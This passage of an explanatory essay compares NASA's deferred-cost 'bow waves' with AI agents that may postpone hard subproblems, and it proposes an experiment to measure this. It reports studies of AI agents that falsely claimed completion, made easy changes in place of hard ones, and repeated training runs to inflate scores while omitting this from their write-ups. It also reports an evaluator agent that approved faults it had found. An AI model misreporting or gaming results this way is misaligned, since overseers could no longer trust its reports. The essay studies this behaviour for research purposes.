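Other projects left out risks. Team members on LADEE, a lunar orbiter, were too confident about their own parts of the project and reported too few risks. An outside estimator added risks from earlier missions, which raised the projected baseline by $27 million and eight months. The mission still went 12 percent over its development budget.

Webb's 2011 replan shows how coarse planning can weaken the method. The schedule behind its analysis included 46 activities lasting from 500 to more than 1,000 days. Its critical path consisted of six general support activities, each exactly 2,238 days long. Analysts could not tell what work some of the long activities contained or where to attach the risks. Simulating different durations for such activities does not reveal difficult tasks missing from the schedule.

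The policy does little about unstable yearly funding, which drove much of Webb's postponed work. NASA managers told the inspector general that the policy had helped somewhat, though, because officials were less willing to change a project's budget once it had been through the analysis. NASA's *Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level (JCL) Requirements Updates* (2019) revised the requirements for projects costing $1 billion or more but still required the analysis when a project is approved for construction.

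### What the latest reviews measure

In July 2025 GAO reviewed 53 major NASA projects that had finished development or been in its last phase since 2009. Thirty had stayed below the 15 percent overrun at which NASA must notify Congress. Three projects in Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, accounted for nearly $7 billion, almost half of the overruns. This fits the inspector general's worry that success on small missions might not carry over to large ones. But GAO's figures do not separate the effect of the confidence policy from that of other changes.

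The July 2026 review looks better at first. GAO found that only three of the 18 projects in development had reported new cost overruns in the past year, totalling $501 million, and only two had reported delays, of one month each. The IMAP space probe launched three months before its committed date with $22 million of development reserve left, which NASA moved into the probe's operating budget.

Some projects were in trouble even though they had not reported missing a committed date. Key demonstrations for the lander that will carry astronauts to the Moon were more than a year late, but the delays fit within the project's official schedule. A launch tower project had reported no overrun, although GAO calculated that the contractor's costs could exceed what the baseline allowed by more than $100 million. An upgraded version of NASA's Moon rocket, which accounted for $229 million of the new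 cost overruns, had stayed within its official schedule by using all but one month of its time reserve. NASA stopped work on the tower and the upgrade in 2026, partly because it changed its plans for the Moon missions.

The portfolio's total overrun is an even less reliable sign of progress, because it counts only projects still in development. GAO reported that it fell from $7.6 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2024, mainly because two expensive projects had finished and dropped out of the total. It was about $4.7 billion in 2026. The Orion crew capsule, which flew astronauts around the Moon in April, accounts for about $3.5 billion of that and will drop out next year.

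## Whether AI planners postpone hard subproblems

An AI planner is an AI system that divides a task into subproblems, orders them and revises that order as work proceeds. Most current AI planners are agents, which are language models that choose an action, such as editing a file or running a test, look at the result and choose again. Project managers at NASA replan every few months or years, but AI planners can replan after every action, so even a slight tendency to leave the hard part for later would have many chances to take effect.

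An AI planner postpones a hard subproblem, in the sense that matters for a bow wave, if it could start on the subproblem but repeatedly puts it off when replanning, reports progress on the rest, and finishes worse or not at all as a result. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to write the buoy's software: a display, a data logger, an alarm, and a routine that corrects the salinity readings as the sensor drifts. If the routine, which is the hard part, doesn't work at the end, that alone doesn't prove the agent postponed it.

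| What the agent did | What to call it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Started the routine at step 10 and spent 60 steps failing | Inability | Give it all 100 steps for the routine alone, and it still fails |
| Finished the other parts by step 40 and ended the run | Stopping early | 60 steps are unspent |
| Wrote a routine that returns the raw reading and reported it as done | False claim of completion | Run a test that the agent didn't write |
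| Polished the other parts until step 90, with the routine always next on its list | Postponement | Make it start the routine at step 10, and it succeeds |

In one run, an agent might postpone a hard routine until step 90, fail to write it in ten steps, and then claim that it works. Postponement is the hardest of these to establish, because someone has to rerun the project with the hard part moved earlier. Few published studies of AI agents have done anything like this.

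Difficulty also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, such as how often the agent succeeds on the subproblem in isolation, because agents may not know which parts are hard. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that many lack a human-like sense of difficulty and gather as much information for a one-line change to a web page as for a complex job. Such an agent could still put off hard work, but perhaps because the work is long, vague or likely to interfere with something else.

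### When milestone rewards favour easy work

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task of fifty or so actions, it gives little information about which ones helped. Many developers therefore add rewards for milestones, which can change the order of work that yields the most reward.

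Suppose a project has four easy subproblems, which take one step each and always succeed, and a hard one, which takes four steps and succeeds half the time. If the hard one fails, the project ends. The agent scores 20 points for finishing everything and loses 1 for each step. An agent that starts with the hard subproblem gains 10 points and loses 6 on average, for an expected score of 4. An agent that does the easy ones first also gains 10 on average but always loses 8, for an expected score of 2. The hard subproblem should therefore come first, as the rule for ordering risky work also implies.

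Now suppose the trainer adds 2 to the reward for each finished subproblem. The easy-first agent always collects 8, and half the time it collects another 2. The hard-first agent collects 10 half the time and nothing otherwise.

| Reward | Hard first | Easy first |
|---|---|---|
| For the finished project only | 4 | 2 |
| Plus 2 per finished subproblem | 9 | 11 |
| The same, with the credit taken back at the end | 4 | 2 |

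The trainer wanted finished projects, but the bonus has made easy-first the better order. In this example any bonus above 1 has that effect.

The last row is an example of potential-based reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this form of extra credit leaves the best plan unchanged. The trainer assigns each state of the project a number Φ, its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives its normal reward plus

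γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the example γ is 1 and Φ is 2 for each finished subproblem, so the agent still gets 2 whenever it finishes one. But the potential must be zero once the project ends, whether it succeeded or not, so the agent loses all of this credit at the last step. An easy-first agent that fails on the hard subproblem gains 8 along the way and then loses 8.

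The same cancellation happens with any potential. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, and the two amounts are equal after discounting. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every plan. The agent gets earlier feedback, but no order of work gains an advantage.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used milestone rewards to train an agent that carries out tasks on websites. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into subgoals, and a separate model learns to estimate how far the agent has got through the task. For each action, the agent receives its normal reward plus a weighted share of the increase in estimated progress.

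This looks like potential-based shaping, and Wang and colleagues explain that theory, but they write that their method relaxes its conditions because nobody knows the true potentials in such a complex setting. Their estimate keeps changing during training, and the formula does not return progress to zero at the end, so an agent that completed two of four subgoals and then failed would keep roughly half of the progress credit. Each subgoal counts equally, however hard it is, like the equal budgets in the ten-package project. As safeguards, Wang and colleagues derive the progress signal from successful runs and use a separate model, trained only on final outcomes, to predict whether the agent will succeed.

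On a set of 165 website tasks, a small open model trained with the milestone rewards completed 43.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the same model trained with an earlier method. These success rates don't measure whether the agent left harder subgoals until later. Website tasks also give an agent little room to postpone them, because it has to find a page before it can press a button there.

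### An easy step instead of the required one

The closest direct measurement of task order comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent moves objects by typing commands. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models there. Three were decision models, which quickly pick an option from a list instead of writing out an answer. The other three were general language models that answered the same questions with their reasoning switched off.

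JEV, a decision model, completed 70.8 percent of tasks with two subgoals that could be done in any order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. It completed 14.7 percent of tasks with a required order, such as heating a mug and then putting it on a side table. In many of the failures, the agent put the mug on the table without heating it.

Liu and colleagues collected 116 moments of this kind, in which the agent could complete the easy subgoal in one action but still had to complete the other one first. They asked each model for its next action under the full goal and under a goal that left out the easy part. The table shows how JEV distributed its probability.

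| Goal | Steps towards heating (or cleaning or cooling) | Putting the object down | Other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subgoals | 14.6% | 63.8% | 21.6% |
| Without the easy subgoal | 77.6% | 2.5% | 19.9% |

All six models shifted in the same direction. Inability can't explain this, because JEV usually chose the right step once the easy one was no longer available.

This mistake is more like planning with a short window than postponing hard work. Heating a mug is not difficult for these models, only several steps further off than putting it down. Each model also made a single choice from a list, without writing a plan or reporting progress, so agents that reason at length before acting might not make this mistake.

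Liu and colleagues told the models to consider dependencies between the requirements, but this changed success rates from the same starting points by only −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. A worked example about the mug raised one model's success rate from 41.7 to 58.3 percent but barely helped another. Decider v1.2, a decision model fine-tuned from the general model that scored 41.7 percent, succeeded 89.7 percent of the time from these starting points without any hint, so training can apparently remove much of the problem. But Decider still completed only 18.8 percent of full heating tasks.

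Reviewing only the next step could encourage the same mistake, because the reviewer, like the agent, doesn't see what an action leads to. Liu and colleagues tested this by having the models score actions from successful runs. JEV gave actions an average of 0.41 out of 1 for helping to achieve the goal when it was shown the run only up to that action, and 0.59 when it was shown the whole run. The other five models also gave higher scores when shown the whole run.

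Liu and colleagues also trained a small model with JEV's scores for each action, as well as a reward for success. JEV gave these scores after seeing the whole run. The model completed 82.9 percent of all tasks, compared with 72.8 percent when they rewarded only success. On the ordered tasks it completed 86.8 percent, although JEV itself managed only 14.7 percent. Rewarding single steps therefore doesn't have to teach an agent to do easy work first. In the invented project, the trainer rewarded each subproblem as soon as the agent finished it, whatever happened next, while JEV's scores depended on what the action had led to.

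### Limited context and ticked-off tasks

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job can fill it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in March 2026 that some models begin wrapping up too early as they approach their own estimate of the limit. Its engineers called this "context anxiety" and found it was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They dealt with it by repeatedly starting a fresh agent with a written handover from the last one.

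Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the engineers put Claude Opus 4.5 in the same system, it no longer stopped early and the fresh starts were no longer useful. Stopping early leaves the hard part undone only if the hard part was last, but the example still shows how quickly such a habit can disappear from one model to the next, which is a reason to distrust findings about older models.

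Weaker models may still stop early. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, noticed that weaker models sometimes used surprisingly little context on long tasks, apparently because their reasoning got worse and the run ended before they had put in enough effort. Handing each part to a fresh agent improved results, most of all for smaller models, but only when the instructions specified each part's inputs and outputs. With vaguer instructions, a single agent did as well or better. A vague planning package causes similar trouble for a human team.

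An agent that starts each session fresh may keep postponing the same task without knowing it. The assumption that a naive planner never learns from repeatedly putting off a task is strong for a person but reasonable for an agent that starts each session with only a to-do list. If the list has the entry "salinity routine: next" but doesn't record that the last three sessions also skipped it, the new agent can't know that they did.

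Counting finished tasks can also hide faults. Anthropic's March post describes a test in which one agent built a program for making simple video games. The program had the required editors, but the characters didn't respond when an engineer tried to play a game. On a list of features, the program would have looked mostly finished. Anthropic then tried three agents: a planner, a builder, and an evaluator that used the program as a customer would. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on criteria for completion, including 27 for one stage. This time the game worked, at over 20 times the cost. The single agent may have failed to detect the fault, so the test doesn't show that it postponed anything.

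A separate evaluator isn't a complete solution. Anthropic's engineer wrote that in early runs the evaluator found real faults, rated them unimportant and approved the work anyway. He revised its instructions several times before he found its grading reasonable.

Wang and colleagues' subgoal lists were also an imperfect measure of success. About 21 percent of runs that completed every subgoal failed the task, and about 40 percent of successful runs skipped at least one subgoal. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 23.0 to 32.1 percent when it kept such a list and checked its progress against it.

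### Cursor's teams of coding agents

The most direct report of AI agents avoiding hard work comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026, describes experiments in which hundreds of agents worked on the same software project, such as a web browser written from scratch. The agents at first had equal status. Each one checked a shared file, claimed a task and updated the file, using a lock so that no two agents claimed the same task. Agents often held the lock for too long, so twenty of them got about as much done as two or three.

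Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That worked better, but the agents "avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead", and the work went on for long periods without progress.

Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each completed their assigned task, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin reported that this solved most of the coordination problems. The agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code for the browser. Goldman (2026) described the browser as buggy and incomplete in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

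This is weak evidence that difficulty was the cause. Lin published no count of the tasks that agents passed over, no measure of their difficulty, and no test of the same tasks on an agent working alone. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin instead attributed the behavior to agents avoiding conflict with each other. A big change to a shared program affects many files and is likely to collide with another agent's work. If the hard tasks were also the big ones, agents that were only avoiding collisions would have left the hard tasks undone.

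The new roles would have helped under either explanation, because a worker with an assigned task can't choose an easier one. Each worker in Cursor's final design also had its own copy of the code, which would reduce collisions.

Lin's later post describes other failures that outwardly resemble a bow wave. A single agent, told to build the browser from a detailed plan, got stuck on complex parts and often claimed success when it was far from finished. In a later version, one lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work. It created only a few narrow tasks and also claimed to be finished too early. Lin thought it had too many jobs at once. The final design gave a chief planner responsibility for the whole project and did not let it write code.

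The wording of instructions also mattered. Agents told to "generate many tasks" produced few, while those asked for 20 to 100 made more ambitious plans. Telling agents "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminding them to finish. (A TODO is a note in the code that marks unfinished work.) Lin also warned that agents given a list of specific things to do concentrate on those and neglect the rest.

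But the agents didn't always choose easy work. When Cursor gave them vague instructions to implement the browser's specifications, they worked in depth on obscure features. Their plans had the wrong priorities, which is a different problem from avoiding difficulty.

Cursor also postponed some work on purpose. When it required every change to be completely correct, one small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. So Cursor let small errors through, to be fixed soon afterwards, and recommended a final round of repairs before release. Lin reported that the number of errors stayed small and steady, which suggests that the postponed repairs were not becoming a growing backlog.

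### Work that no agent owns

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured the behavior that Cursor had only described. They compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

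Programs built by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two other models.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all the models, a single agent's program caught on average 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

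They attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, since each agent kept to its own module and nobody was responsible for the whole. The manager's plan assigned no one to test the assembled program. A human team might discover such work late, as errors in Ford and Sterman's projects were discovered in testing. But difficulty probably wasn't why the agents neglected this testing, since single agents running on the same models did it more often.

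Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, raised the teams' results by about 26 points. Having the manager write a safety specification as well was the most reliable remedy. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help.

The evidence is weaker for the second programming task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study tested only Claude models, so agents from other developers may behave differently.

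### Overstated reports and unanswered questions

Research agents also sometimes finish the routine parts and leave the hard question open. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

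The study attributes the failure to weaknesses other than postponement, including poor judgement of what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to setbacks and an inability to back out of dead ends, though from outside it looks like the ten-package project after eight packages. The agents also had to do some of the engineering first, because they couldn't answer the questions without running experiments. Inability explains the result better than postponement does, but the study also lists poor awareness of resources, which could include leaving too little time for the hard part.

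*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

When Fable 5 and Sol struggled, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them. Both described their new methods at length, although the methods had little effect. A reader of either write-up would have thought the hard part was going well.

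In the repeated runs, easy work took the place of hard work and used computing that the models could have put toward new ideas. This is probably not why they failed, though. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match its result. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried the published method and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that agents overstate their progress, but weak evidence that they put off work they could have done. It also supports having someone other than the agent check the result, as with independent cost estimates.

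Newer models may be less inclined to make small, safe changes. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a July 2026 post, describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable introduced new ideas. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none, so they started from the previous record-holding program and mostly made minor adjustments, such as shortening its training schedule. If older models kept to minor changes because they had no better ideas, this pattern too reflects inability.

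### Which human causes carry over

Of the causes of bow waves, short planning windows apply most directly to AI agents. The US five-year defence plan sets no limit on spending in year 6, and an agent's session can end without a penalty for the work it leaves unfinished. A handover note partly serves as a terminal cost, provided that the next agent considers its contents or the reward depends on them.

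SPI counts every $10,000 package equally, and Wang and colleagues' progress estimate counts every subgoal equally, so both give easy work as much credit as hard work. A manager reads about SPI and may respond to it, whereas a training reward shapes the agent's behaviour directly over thousands of attempts. A badly designed reward could therefore have a stronger effect than a badly designed report.

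Judging by the sepsis programs, AI planners also seem to have trouble with divided responsibility, as human organisations do when separate offices decide what to buy and what to pay for.

The comparison with yearly budgets only partly applies to AI agents. Agents have limits on time, computing and text, but usually no later budget period to which they can defer work. A developer could recreate the problem by giving each session a fixed allowance and judging the session on whether the agent stayed within that allowance.

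Managers keep quiet about trouble because they expect to work with the same colleagues for years, and military services estimate low to win approval. An AI agent has no career to protect, but the models in the Epoch AI test still overstated their results, so overstatement doesn't require these human motives. Training that rewards a convincing report could also cause it, though that test can't show whether it did.

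Agents running on the same model are likely to share any tendency to avoid hard problems, whereas a team of engineers has varied habits and may include someone who enjoys them. However, researchers can put an agent back at the same point in a task and change one thing, as Liu and colleagues did 116 times, which nobody could do with a project like the Webb telescope.

### An experiment that would measure postponement

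The researchers would first build a set of small programming subproblems and give each one to the agent on its own, perhaps 50 times, to measure how often it succeeds and how many steps it takes. An automatic test that the agent can't change would decide whether each attempt worked.

They would then combine subproblems into projects that end as soon as any part fails. The parts would not depend on each other, so the agent could take them in any order. Here is one such project, with invented figures.

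| Subproblem | Steps | Success rate alone | Steps ÷ chance of failure | Other agents editing the same files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 10 | 95% | 200 | No |
| B, hard | 10 | 50% | 20 | No |
| C, long | 40 | 95% | 800 | No |
| D, contested | 10 | 95% | 200 | Yes |

The ordering rule puts B first, then A and D in either order, then C. That order takes 37.8 steps on average, including the projects that fail. The order A, D, C, B takes 64.2, about 70 percent more. An agent that leaves C until last is following the rule, so not every delay would count as a fault in the experiment.

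The subproblems differ in one respect at a time to separate the possible causes. Agents that put off B are avoiding difficulty, while agents that put off D are avoiding conflict, which is how Lin later explained what happened at Cursor. In Cursor's project, the difficult work may also have been the work that risked conflict.

Every ten steps, the agent would have to stop, write a new plan for the remaining work and report its progress. The researchers would count how many times it skipped B. The written plans would also help show why. A planner with present bias always plans to do B next and then doesn't, while a short-window planner leaves B out of the plan.

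An agent that chose its order at random would leave B until last in about five of 20 projects, and in ten or more only about 1.4 percent of the time. A count of ten would therefore be fair evidence that the agent tends to postpone B, but it wouldn't show that postponing B did any harm. To test for harm, the researchers would run the same projects in fixed orders, with B first in some runs and last in others. If the agent takes fewer steps with B first, as the rule predicts, the order it chose for itself was adding steps. If the order makes no difference, for instance because the agent now fails at B far more often than it did when B was its only task, something other than the order is the explanation.

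Unused steps would reveal an agent that stops early, and comparing its progress reports with the automatic test results would reveal false claims. An agent that has finished A, C and D should say that the remaining part has an even chance of failing, because "75 percent complete" would be true but misleading.

Some agents would get the step counts and success rates from the table, and others wouldn't. If agents put B first only when they have the figures, their problem is judging difficulty, and better estimates might fix it. If they leave B until last even with the figures, the cause is probably how they plan or what their training rewarded.

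Researchers could test the effect of rewards by training copies of one small model in three ways: with a reward only for finished projects, with an added bonus for each finished subproblem, and with the potential-based version of that bonus. The theory predicts that only the plain bonus will change which order is best, and that it will favour leaving B until later. Training may not find the best order in any of the three cases, so the comparison would also show how much the theory matters in practice. A small version should be affordable, since Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and paid $22 to $30 per training run for JEV's scores.

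Later versions would need more realistic projects. Independent subproblems of known difficulty make the ordering rule exact, but the most expensive bow waves occur when other work depends on the missing part. In a second version, B could determine the format of the data that A, C and D use, so an agent that finished those three first would have to redo some of the work. Researchers could then measure the rework directly, which the Webb panel could only estimate from experience.
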